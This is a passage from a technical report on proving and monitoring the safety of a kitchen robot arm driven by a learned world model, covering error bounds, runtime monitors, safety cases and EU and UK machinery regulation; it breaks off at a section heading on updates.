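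Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build a model good enough for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard. A robot arm in a kitchen has the same measurement problem on a small scale, since it may lack data on whether a jug is full. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need a model of biology far beyond current science. He supports formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

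Supporters reply that AI is making proofs much easier to produce, so the limited use of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to what is possible now. This is a good answer to worries about the difficulty of proofs, but it does not meet Dickson's objection, which concerns the premises. For example, Mittal and Gupta used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify key steps in their argument about coverage. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows if the same input always leads to the same distribution of outcomes, but it cannot check whether that premise holds in the robot's surroundings, where someone may have spilled oil.

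How much engineers can prove about a robot near people depends on how detailed the world model has to be. The standard formula for separation distance contains a very simple model of a person, in which a hand can move in any direction at up to 2.0 m/s. This model is easy to check and hard to get badly wrong, so engineers can use it to prove useful things, such as how early the arm must brake. But it requires a large margin, because the hand could be 0.8 m away after 0.4 seconds and 4 m away after 2 seconds, which covers the whole counter. A learned model could shrink that margin by predicting where the hand will go, but the proof would then depend on a prediction that only tests can support.

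### People react to the robot

Hands are harder to cover than wet counters, even with plenty of data, because people react to the arm. If it moves faster, someone may pull back early, hesitate, or reach across before it arrives. Recordings of people beside a slow arm then no longer represent people beside the faster one.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for this reaction whenever the policy changes:

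new bound = measured bound under the old policy + β × size of the change in the robot's actions

Here β is the most a person's path can change per unit change in the robot's actions. For the kitchen arm, suppose the measured bound on a hand's position is 120 mm and β is 0.4 m for each 1 m/s of speed. Raising the arm's speed from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s would add 100 mm, for a new bound of 220 mm. After running the new policy, the developer can measure the bound again and may be able to reduce it.

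Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away as the car approached. They set a target of 90% coverage for the pedestrian's path. A bound of about 0.54 m, calibrated only once, ended up covering almost none of the paths. The method with the added margin kept its coverage, and its bound settled at about 0.78 m. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, all the methods avoided collisions because the other aircraft hardly reacted to the change of policy. How much the margin matters therefore depends on how strongly other agents react to the policy.

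The assumption about β is the weak point when real people are involved. A startled person may jerk a hand away when the arm speeds up only slightly, and this jump breaks the assumption just as a toppling bottle breaks the limit on error growth. After a month, people may also trust the arm more and reach closer to it, even if its policy never changes.

*Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a position paper, argues that learning verifiably correct models may not be viable for human-robot collaboration because human interaction is too ambiguous and changeable. It suggests that the robot and the person should build a simple shared model as they work, so that each can see how the other understands the task. A shared model could prevent some misunderstandings, but the paper has no experiments to show how often, and the model wouldn't help if the person isn't paying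 attention to the robot.

The Gemini Robotics Team searched for unsafe behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, by using AI to create scenes with hazards and ambiguous instructions and then running a policy on them in the world model. In the predicted videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

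This is encouraging evidence that a world model can find hazards before anyone is at risk. But the team did not report how many hazards the model missed, so a predicted video without contact would be weak evidence that a scene is safe. The test also checked only whether the gripper would reach the hand, not how hard it would press.

The kitchen arm's assessor needs trials with volunteers to make any claim about people. Each volunteer counts as one case, as each novel object does, so 59 randomly chosen adults who complete a fixed set of handovers without a miss would support the same 95% claim about similar adults. That claim lapses when the developer changes the arm's speed or planner. It also excludes children and anyone the arm startles, so their protection cannot depend on the world model's predictions.

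## Detecting in use that the model has left its tested range

A kitchen robot arm can still encounter conditions that its certificate excludes, such as oily counters or children's hands. It therefore needs a monitor, a program that runs while the arm works and raises an alarm when the model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Where no independent protection would prevent an injury, the monitor is part of a safety function, and an assessor has to test it as one.

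### Uncertainty before acting and surprise after acting

Before the arm moves, a monitor can estimate how uncertain the model's prediction is. This can prevent a bad push from starting, but uncertainty is only an estimate of the error. The monitor can measure the error directly only after the arm moves, when the push is already under way. This measurement, called surprise, is the difference between the predicted state and the observed one.

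The usual measure of uncertainty is disagreement among several predictors. Plan2Explore explores by seeking out situations where the predictors disagree, but a robot working near people should avoid those situations.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested three signals that need no extra training. The first converts the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of its generation. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. Fast motion inflates all three, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 simulated tasks, each signal's correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in magnitude.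 All 200 tasks were in the training data, so this strong correlation shows that the signals can find hard cases in familiar tasks, which is easier than recognising a new situation.

For surprise, a standard method is a running sum called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − b − k)

Here eₜ is the latest error, b is the usual error and k is a small allowance. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit. Suppose b is 4 mm, k is 2 mm and the limit is 20 mm. A single error of 15 mm adds 9 mm to S, which soon falls back to zero if the errors return to their usual size, but repeated errors of 10 mm trigger the alarm at the sixth step.

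Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, used a version of this test to detect doubled gravity and halved motor strength in simulated walking robots. The test compares errors with a rolling baseline, so it responds to abrupt changes but not slow ones, and could miss gradual wear in a gripper. After an alarm, Yang's program discards old data and retrains the model. A certified arm should stop instead, because retraining produces a model that nobody has tested.

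### UNISafe: treating uncertain predictions as hazards

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, make a robot avoid uncertain predictions in the same way as it avoids known hazards. Their method, UNISafe, has five steps:

1. Several small predictors, five in the robot-arm experiments, each predict the next latent state as a bell-shaped distribution.
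2. The program averages the distributions and measures the spread of the result, using a quantity called entropy. It then subtracts the average entropy of the separate distributions. The remainder, u, is near zero if all the predictors give the same wide distribution, and large if each is confident of a different outcome.
3. Conformal prediction sets a threshold ε for u, using held-out recordings from familiar conditions.
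4. The program computes a safety margin, min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}. A classifier supplies ℓ, which is negative for known failures, and κ is a scaling constant. The margin is therefore negative if the state is a known failure or if the prediction is too uncertain.
5. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces a value V and a backup policy. V estimates the smallest margin the robot will meet even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The robot carries out its intended action if V stays above a small limit, and otherwise follows the backup policy.

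The researchers tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 attempts, 90 of them failures. They replayed the actions from 50 other attempts that had toppled the tower. With UNISafe correcting the actions, the tower fell in 8% of the replays, compared with 82% for a similar filter that ignored uncertainty. With only 50 replays, UNISafe's true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

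In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 different starts, UNISafe cut failures from 41% to 20%, but its extra caution raised the share of attempts that the robot never finished from 1% to 8%.

### C3: confidence for each region of a predicted video

UNISafe gives one uncertainty value for a whole predicted state. A kitchen arm could also use a measure that shows whether the uncertain part of the prediction is a mug or a patch of wall. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called C3 that provides this. A small network takes the video model's internal features and the robot's actions as input. For each small region of the predicted video, it outputs a confidence q, the probability that the error there is below a chosen threshold.

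One version trains this network with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability that the region is accurate, and y is 1 if it was accurate and 0 if it was not. The average penalty is smallest when q matches how often such regions are accurate. For example, if regions of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7.

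Mei and colleagues trained C3 on a large set of robot recordings. They then filmed a real arm in a toy kitchen, with ten runs for each of five kinds of novelty: unfamiliar backgrounds, coloured lighting, extra clutter, new target objects, and items such as a towel attached to the gripper. C3's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and by 17 in the confidence range where the gap was largest. In the examples they show, the low-confidence regions coincide with hallucinated objects and false colours.

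These are good results for unfamiliar scenes, but the theoretical guarantee of calibration covers only the training distribution. Even a perfectly calibrated network may not detect errors. If 90% of regions are accurate, a network that outputs 0.9 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify the inaccurate ones. On ordinary test data, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with a fixed error threshold and −0.17 for one with an adjustable threshold, so many errors received high confidence. As with image scores, an assessor should check the confidence values on the handled object alone. The thresholds apply to latent errors, so the assessor should also relate them to millimetres.

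### Widening the margin after recent errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use surprise to adjust how cautious the robot is. At each step, their program encodes the new camera images and measures how far the resulting latent state is from the predicted one. It uses the errors so far to set a margin, and searches all the states within that margin of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, a backup policy takes over.

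The margin comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by Gibbs and Candès, for data whose distribution may keep changing. Its update rule is:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The margin is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − αₜ)⌉-th smallest of the n errors so far. A miss lowers αₜ, which moves the margin toward the largest errors.

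The table shows an illustrative run with Cao and Bansal's settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. The run starts from the 19 calibration errors in the earlier conformal example, and the counter becomes slippery at step 2.

| Step | αₜ | Margin | New error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 25 mm | 18 mm | Covered |
| 2 | 0.21 | 25 mm | 40 mm | Miss |
| 3 | 0.17 | 36 mm | 45 mm | Miss |
| 4 | 0.13 | 45 mm | 48 mm | Miss |
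| 5 | 0.09 | 48 mm | 30 mm | Covered |

The margin nearly doubles in three steps, but each increase follows a miss. The guarantee reflects this. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT)

This guarantee holds however the conditions change and does not require exchangeability. But it covers only the long-run average miss rate, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee. With the settings in the table, the limit is 17/T, so the kitchen arm would need 1,700 steps, or nearly three minutes, before its miss rate was guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 20%. The misses could still cluster in the second when someone reaches for the cup. With a target miss rate of 0.1%, a guarantee of being within 0.1 percentage points of the target would take about 21,000 steps, or 35 minutes.

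The basic rule can also make the margin infinite, for example after five straight misses starting from αₜ = 0.2. Cao and Bansal prevent this with a cap set from calibration runs, but the cap weakens the guarantee. With the settings for their real robot, the theorem allows errors to exceed the margin in up to 45% of steps, plus an allowance for short runs, and holds with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is doubtful in an unseen situation.

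Cao and Bansal's method worked well in practice. They had a Franka arm throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, and replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, about two-thirds of a second, the best of three other filters rescued half as many failed throws as their method did. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many throws, because the violent action itself was unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

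### How monitors fail

Predictors trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. All the training data came from normal ground, so UNISafe's predictors all predicted the normal speed. They disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. The method based on observed errors steered the car away in time. A robot arm's predictors could fail in the same way on an oily kitchen counter that looks dry.

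Errors can also go undetected in long rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step latent rollouts in four simulated movement tasks and compared the disagreement among five predictors with the true error. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error kept growing. The rollouts had drifted toward states common in the training data, where the predictors agree. A monitor that checks only the final step could therefore approve a prediction that went wrong near the start. It should record the highest disagreement across the whole rollout, and the arm should replace predicted states with real observations as often as possible.

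This drift also limits any check of whether a predicted state looks familiar, including the in-domain region of SLS². *MEND* (2026) proposes moving suspicious parts of a predicted state toward valid ones, or saving the flagged predictions for later training. Such repairs carry a related risk, since a repaired prediction may look more normal without being more accurate. The monitor should therefore keep the original alarm.

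Thresholds are another weak point because developers set them with data from known conditions. UNISafe's conformal guarantee limits how often familiar situations cause false alarms, but not how often the monitor misses a new situation. In another simulated driving task, raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it detected from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject more safe states but barely improved its detection of unsafe ones.

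### Testing a monitor

The assessor has to introduce novelties deliberately to measure how often a monitor misses a problem. For the kitchen arm, these might include a film of oil, a hidden weight in a mug, a displaced camera and a dummy hand. The developer should not know all of them in advance, or the monitor may detect only the ones the developer knew about. Real failures are also useful, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* includes a dataset of normal and failed runs by two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre.

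The assessor should report three measurements:

- **Missed alarm rate.** Among the trials in which the error exceeded 50 mm, this is the share with no alarm or one that came too late to stop the arm.
- **False alarm rate.** This is the number of alarms per hour when the predictions are within the limit. It includes alarms about harmless novelties, such as a mug in a new colour.
- **Warning time.** This is the time from the alarm to the moment when the object would reach a person if the arm did not brake.

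Each kind of novelty needs its own trials. For oil spread in one particular way, 59 trials without a missed alarm support an upper limit of 5% on the missed alarm rate, as with novel objects. The C3 study had ten runs for each novelty, which would support a limit of only 26% even if all ten were perfect.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with a single score instead. Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, compared monitors on 700 ordinary movement sequences and 5,250 artificially altered ones. A simple measure of disagreement with a learned model scored 0.982, which means a randomly chosen altered sequence had a 98.2% chance of being rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Taking the maximum of several different signals scored only 0.957, so adding signals does not always help.

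Such scores are useful for comparing monitors, but they do not measure how often false alarms would interrupt people. At the kitchen arm's 1,800 predictions an hour, false alarms on 1% of predictions would mean 18 interruptions an hour. The rate has to be 1 in 14,400 for one false alarm in an eight-hour day. Setting the alarm threshold for that rate by conformal prediction takes at least 14,399 ordinary rollouts, or eight hours of motion. The monitor also has to remain useful when conditions change. In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions but often stalled.

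### Warning time for the kitchen-counter arm

Suppose the arm is pushing a mug at 0.5 m/s when someone puts a hand on the counter 200 mm in front of the mug. The mug would reach the hand in 0.4 seconds. The next camera image may take 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the monitor needs another 0.04 seconds to process it, about the time Cao and Bansal report. That leaves a warning time of 0.26 seconds. Except for the monitor's processing time, these figures are illustrative.

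The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop. While braking steadily, it covers as much distance as it would in 0.15 seconds at full speed, so it needs at least 0.25 seconds of warning. After the hand arrives, the mug travels 195 mm, 120 mm at full speed and 75 mm during braking, and stops 5 mm from the hand.

| Case | When the alarm comes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hand arrives during the push | At the next image | The mug stops 5 mm short |
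| Same, but the monitor waits for a second image to confirm | 0.1 seconds later | The mug hits the hand at about 0.39 m/s |
| Same as the first case, but on an oily counter | At the next image | The mug slides 10 mm farther and touches the hand |
| Hand is there before the push, and the predictors disagree | Before the arm moves | The push never starts |
| Hand is there before the push, and the predictors agree on a clear path | At contact | The arm pushes against the hand until it can stop |

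Waiting for a second image is a common way to reduce false alarms, but here it causes a collision at more than the 0.23 m/s calculated earlier for a pinned hand. The last case is the most serious because the alarm comes only after contact. The hand appears in both the model's input and its predicted images, so nothing looks surprising until the mug fails to slide through the fingers. Slowing the arm would help with a hand that arrives late, but it would not make this alarm come any sooner than contact.

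### What the robot should do after an alarm

Stopping is sensible when the arm is pushing an empty cup, but other tasks may need more than one response. UNISafe's safety filter switches the robot to a backup policy when the intended action looks unsafe. If the backup action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks a person for help. In the Jenga task, the filter still worked after a modest change in a block's colour, while larger visual changes made the robot halt.

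Checking the backup action is useful because UNISafe's backup policy, like Cao and Bansal's, was trained inside the world model. If the model is wrong about friction, both the original plan and the backup action could be wrong, and comparing predictors that share the error would not reveal it. For a kitchen arm, a few simple responses that do not rely on the world model are probably easier to justify.

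The right response depends on what the robot is doing. If it is carrying a pan of soup at 0.5 m/s, braking over one second instead of 0.3 seconds reduces the liquid's tilt from about 10 degrees to 3, but the pan travels 250 mm instead of 75 mm. The arm can use the gentler stop only if it has that much clear space. Once stopped, it should keep its grip powered, because some grippers would drop the pan if they lost power.

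If the arm has pinned someone's hand, it should back away a few millimetres rather than freeze, because freezing would keep the pressure on the hand. The arm needs a force or contact sensor to recognise this case, and it must retreat slowly in case something is behind it.

A robot that balances on legs or on a ball may fall onto someone if it cuts its motors. It has to keep its balance controller running while it moves away or lowers itself to a stable position, so the controller also needs safety evidence. A kitchen arm bolted to the counter does not have this problem.

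| State of the robot | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Pushing an empty cup | Brake and stay still |
| Carrying hot liquid with clear space ahead | Slow down gently, keep hold and wait for a person |
| Carrying hot liquid toward someone close by | Brake as hard as tests show the pan can take without spilling, and keep hold |
| Pressing on a hand | Stop pushing and back away slowly |
| Balancing | Keep the balance controller running and move to a stable position |

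The assessor should test each response together with the alarm that triggers it, using full pans and an instrumented dummy hand. When the arm is carrying hot liquid close to someone, there may be no safe braking rate. If so, the developer has to prevent the situation, for example by requiring a lid or keeping the arm from carrying hot liquids while anyone is within reach.

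## Assembling the safety case and meeting standards and law

The tests, error bounds, monitors and stops each deal with part of the risk, and engineers use a safety case to show that together they make the arm safe enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Writing the argument out exposes gaps between pieces of evidence. For example, 3,000 clean trials don't show that the arm is safe if the model installed in the kitchen is a later version than the one tested.

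### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a machine-learning component's safety case as engineers develop the component. It has six stages with 17 activities, and each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a claim. The right-hand column below applies the stages to the kitchen-counter arm.

| Stage | Task | Kitchen-counter arm |
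|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Do not push or carry an object into someone's hand |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the model | 50 mm over 20 steps, with at most 1 miss in 1,000 |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Counts of contacts, loads and speeds; days and objects held out |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | Records of training choices and replay tests |
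| 5. Verification | Test the finished model with separate data | 3,000 trials with actions chosen by the planner |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system | Trials with the planner, monitor and stops running together |

The second stage turns a vague safety goal into requirements an assessor can test. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the model, this translates into a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The kitchen arm's 50 mm limit came from its clearance calculation in the same way.

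The first stage of AMLAS can also allocate a less demanding requirement to the learned component if a component that does not use machine learning provides redundancy. But the method takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, and its argument lists their correctness as an assumption. York's companion method, SACE, is higher-level and covers the whole system in eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

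AMLAS focuses on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model once on examples with known answers. It suits a world model trained on recorded play quite well, since each recording contains the outcome the model should have predicted. Its data stage is less suitable, because developers are meant to specify the data before collecting them, but an exploring robot chooses its own. The kitchen arm's developer therefore has to compare the data with the specification afterwards and fill the gaps. AMLAS is even less suited to a model that retrains itself in use.

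AMLAS requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency brake for avoiding pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process generates.

### A safety case for the kitchen-counter arm

Suppose the arm works beside trained adults in a staff canteen where all hot liquids have lids. The top claim might be that version 1 of the arm is safe enough to push and carry the ten listed objects at this counter. Six sub-claims support it. All the entries are illustrative.

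| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified equipment keeps the arm and its load from injuring anyone, whatever the model predicts | Component certificates, stopping times, contact forces on a dummy hand | The installer set the speed and force limits correctly | An object can pin a hand against the wall, where the permitted speed is far lower |
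| A 50 mm error leaves enough clearance | The calculation from 120 mm of clearance | The friction coefficient is at least 0.3 | Oil halves the friction, leaving room for an error of only 15 mm |
| The play data cover the certified conditions | Counts of events by load and speed | Labels and weights are correct | Nobody recorded how full the jug was |
| The model misses at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 planner-chosen trials without a miss | Trials are independent and resemble real use | One object causes most of the misses |
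| The arm reacts safely when conditions change | 59 trials for each staged change, with no missed alarm | Staged changes resemble real ones | All the predictors make the same mistake |
| The installed system is the tested one | Version records for the model, planner and monitor | Nobody can bypass the records | An automatic update changed the planner's settings |

The assessor should try to confirm each doubt, for instance by oiling the counter or looking for a place where the arm could trap a hand. If a doubt remains, the top claim must exclude the situation it concerns or the design must change.

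The sub-claims about prediction and monitoring provide less assurance together than they seem to. Suppose the model misses in 1 prediction out of 1,000 and the monitor fails to detect 1 miss in 20. If these failures are independent, one prediction in 20,000 is an undetected miss, or about one every 11 hours of continuous handling. But if oil causes both to fail at once, the monitor may detect none of the misses, and the rate of undetected misses rises to 1.8 an hour. An assessor with 95% confidence in each of the two sub-claims can also have as little as 90% confidence that both are true.

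The case therefore depends mostly on the first sub-claim and on the lids. If the canteen carried soup in open pans, the certified equipment would no longer deal with the worst hazard, because a correct stop can still spill the soup. The world model would then perform a safety function, and the evidence for it is far too weak for performance level d.

### What UK regulators expect

In September 2024, six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority, discussed the evidence they want to see for autonomous robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion without attributing views to particular bodies.

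Several of the expectations closely match the kitchen arm's case. The case should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Testing should combine simulation with physical trials, starting in restricted environments. Developers should show that they considered several designs before choosing one, and that human operators can intervene. The evidence should be proportionate to the complexity of what the robot does.

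The most important expectation for a world model is that testing must show the AI and the safety systems are independent. A monitor that reuses the world model's latent states would have trouble meeting this expectation, because one encoding error could affect both the prediction and the check on it. A related suggestion, from a discussion of nuclear inspection, is to use hardware to compensate for software errors and to limit the safety claims to the parts of the system that are autonomous.

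The workshop covered inspection robots that mostly work away from people, at railways, nuclear sites, piers and fires. Its report is a useful guide to the questions a developer will face, and it supports starting the safety case before the design is fixed. However, it sets no acceptable error rate and has no legal force.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For the categories in Annex I, Part A, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess machines. The notified body can examine the design, approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system, or verify an individual machine.

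Part A includes any safety component that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if only part of its behaviour evolves. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, which is the relevant category for the kitchen arm. This category requires both self-evolving behaviour and a safety function, so it does not apply if certified equipment protects people and the world model only helps the arm work efficiently.

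The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirms that when a learning system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system. The developer should count the planner as part of the system, because the actions it chooses affect the world model's errors.

Annex III contains the safety requirements that every machine must meet where the corresponding hazard exists. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, matters most for a world model.

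| Requirement in section 1.2.1 | Consequence for the kitchen-counter arm |
|---|---|
| "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations" | A wrong prediction must not be enough to hurt someone |
| A self-evolving machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space" | The motion controller enforces fixed limits that learning cannot change |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could be dangerous, including while the machine is learning | The arm does not retrain a safety-related model by itself during use |
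| Pieces that the machine holds must not "fall or be ejected" | The gripper keeps hold after a stop or a power failure |
| Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines record their safety-related decisions, and the data remain available for a year | At eight hours a day, the arm stores about 5 million predictions a year |
| A log of safety software versions remains available for five years after each upload | The log identifies the model, planner and monitor in use on any date |

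These requirements are absolute, but tests of a world model can only support a failure rate. No number of clean trials can show that errors never lead to a hazardous situation. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. That is a weak basis for relying on the model, because the state of the art also includes certified stops and lids. A developer who uses such measures can argue that a wrong prediction would spoil a lunch instead of injuring someone, which is much closer to what section 1.2.1 requires.

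### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, although *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) lists the inclusion of such behaviour among the Regulation's central features. The term clearly covers an arm that keeps learning in the kitchen, but it may not cover an arm whose developer trained the model on 30 hours of play and then froze it.

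The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does. On this reading, the law covers behaviour that emerged from learning, which can be hard to predict even after the learning has stopped. Unlike a conventional safety circuit, a frozen network can respond to a pattern that nobody anticipated. Intertek sells assessment services and would gain from the broad reading, but its argument about risk is sound. As the example of the hand on the counter showed, a frozen world model can pass every test and then fail in a new situation.

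The wording fits the narrow reading better. If every trained model were self-evolving, "self-evolving" would add nothing to the words that follow it, "using machine learning approaches". Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model has no such evolution. The broad reading has some support, because one ground for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology, and that uncertainty applies to frozen models too.

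Official guidance may narrow the disagreement. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission plans to publish its guide to the Regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that the first draft chapters are dated 18 October. But according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the guide will not be binding, so only a court can settle the question.

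Even under the narrow reading, a developer may still need a notified body. If the company sells its hand detector as a separate product, the detector falls under Part B of Annex I, which includes devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are those the EU has officially recognised for showing compliance with a law. None on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation yet, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks. A developer whose frozen model protects people should probably plan for a third-party assessment, since finding out after launch that one was needed would cost much more.

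### The 2026 amendment and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to impose its duties for high-risk systems directly on machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's list where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless Parliament or the member states object. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028.

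Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The rule on accuracy could eventually matter most for world models, but it sets no figure in millimetres or failures per hour.

The legislators made this change mainly because a manufacturer might otherwise have had to apply two sets of rules to the same safety component. They also judged that rules written for machinery would suit the sector better. Avoiding the overlap is reasonable, since a robot's maker has to assess the whole machine anyway. The legislators required the new rules to give protection consistent with the AI Act, but nobody can yet judge whether the protection will be equivalent because, as EUROGIP notes, that will depend on the exact content of the delegated acts.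 The amendment also moved the start of the AI Act's duties for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028, so for about 18 months the Machinery Regulation will apply without detailed requirements for AI.

The dispute over whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving also affects these new requirements. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. If a frozen model is not self-evolving, the arm may need no such assessment, and the delegated act would then not apply to the model either.

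The amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For the kitchen arm, the relevant evidence is the safety case. If it shows that a wrong prediction could scald someone despite all the other protections, the model should be covered even if the developer markets it as a convenience.

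Developers should also check the date of any guidance they follow. The notified bodies' recommendations on AI, issued before the amendment, still include an instruction for assessors to check machinery against the AI Act's own requirements.

### Robots for the home

The same arm may fall under different law in a home. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It does not specify whether a robot arm that handles pans is a household appliance. The Regulation has no general exclusion for consumer products, since it names consumers among the people it protects.

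If the home arm counts as an appliance, the rules on self-evolving safety functions do not apply to it. The low-voltage rules still require a safe product, but they let manufacturers assess their own products. A Wi-Fi connection alone would not trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties either, because third-party assessments that concern only matters such as radio interference do not count under the 2026 amendment. Oddly, an arm beside trained canteen staff could therefore face closer scrutiny than the same arm beside children. A developer who sells to both markets can avoid this by using the canteen's safety case as the minimum for the home and adding evidence that covers children and visitors.

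The Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion may cover the arm during its 30 hours of play, but it does not apply once a canteen starts using the arm.

### What the standards cover

None of the main robot standards sets a test for the accuracy of a world model. An assessor can use ISO 10218:2025 to check the certified equipment in the first sub-claim of the kitchen arm's case, but the standard has no procedure for comparing a predicted mug with a real one. ISO 13482:2014, which covers personal care robots, predates almost all research on learned world models. ISO 25785-1, which is still in development, is for robots that have to balance actively, so it is relevant to humanoids but not to an arm bolted to a counter.

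Two ISO/IEC documents deal directly with AI in safety functions. TR 5469, published in 2024, describes properties, risks and methods, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. Both documents cover AI in general, so a developer who follows them must still decide how to measure rollout error, how many objects to test and how to treat the planner.

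European standards bodies are still working out how far existing standards meet the new law. The Commission's minutes from April 2026 describe a review of about 670 standards, and restrictions will follow where a standard does not cover a new requirement such as AI safety. Until harmonised standards on AI exist for machinery, the 2026 amendment lets manufacturers use those written for the AI Act. Following them creates a legal presumption that the machine meets the corresponding requirements, but this is little evidence that a prediction is accurate to within 50 mm.

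The United States has adopted the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Workplace safety there depends largely on the employer's general duty to prevent recognised hazards, and no federal rule is equivalent to the EU's on self-evolving safety functions. China bases its national standards for industrial robots on ISO 10218 and offers voluntary robot certification. In the EU, the United States and China, the developer therefore has to design and justify the test of the world model.

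### Updates and "substantial modification"

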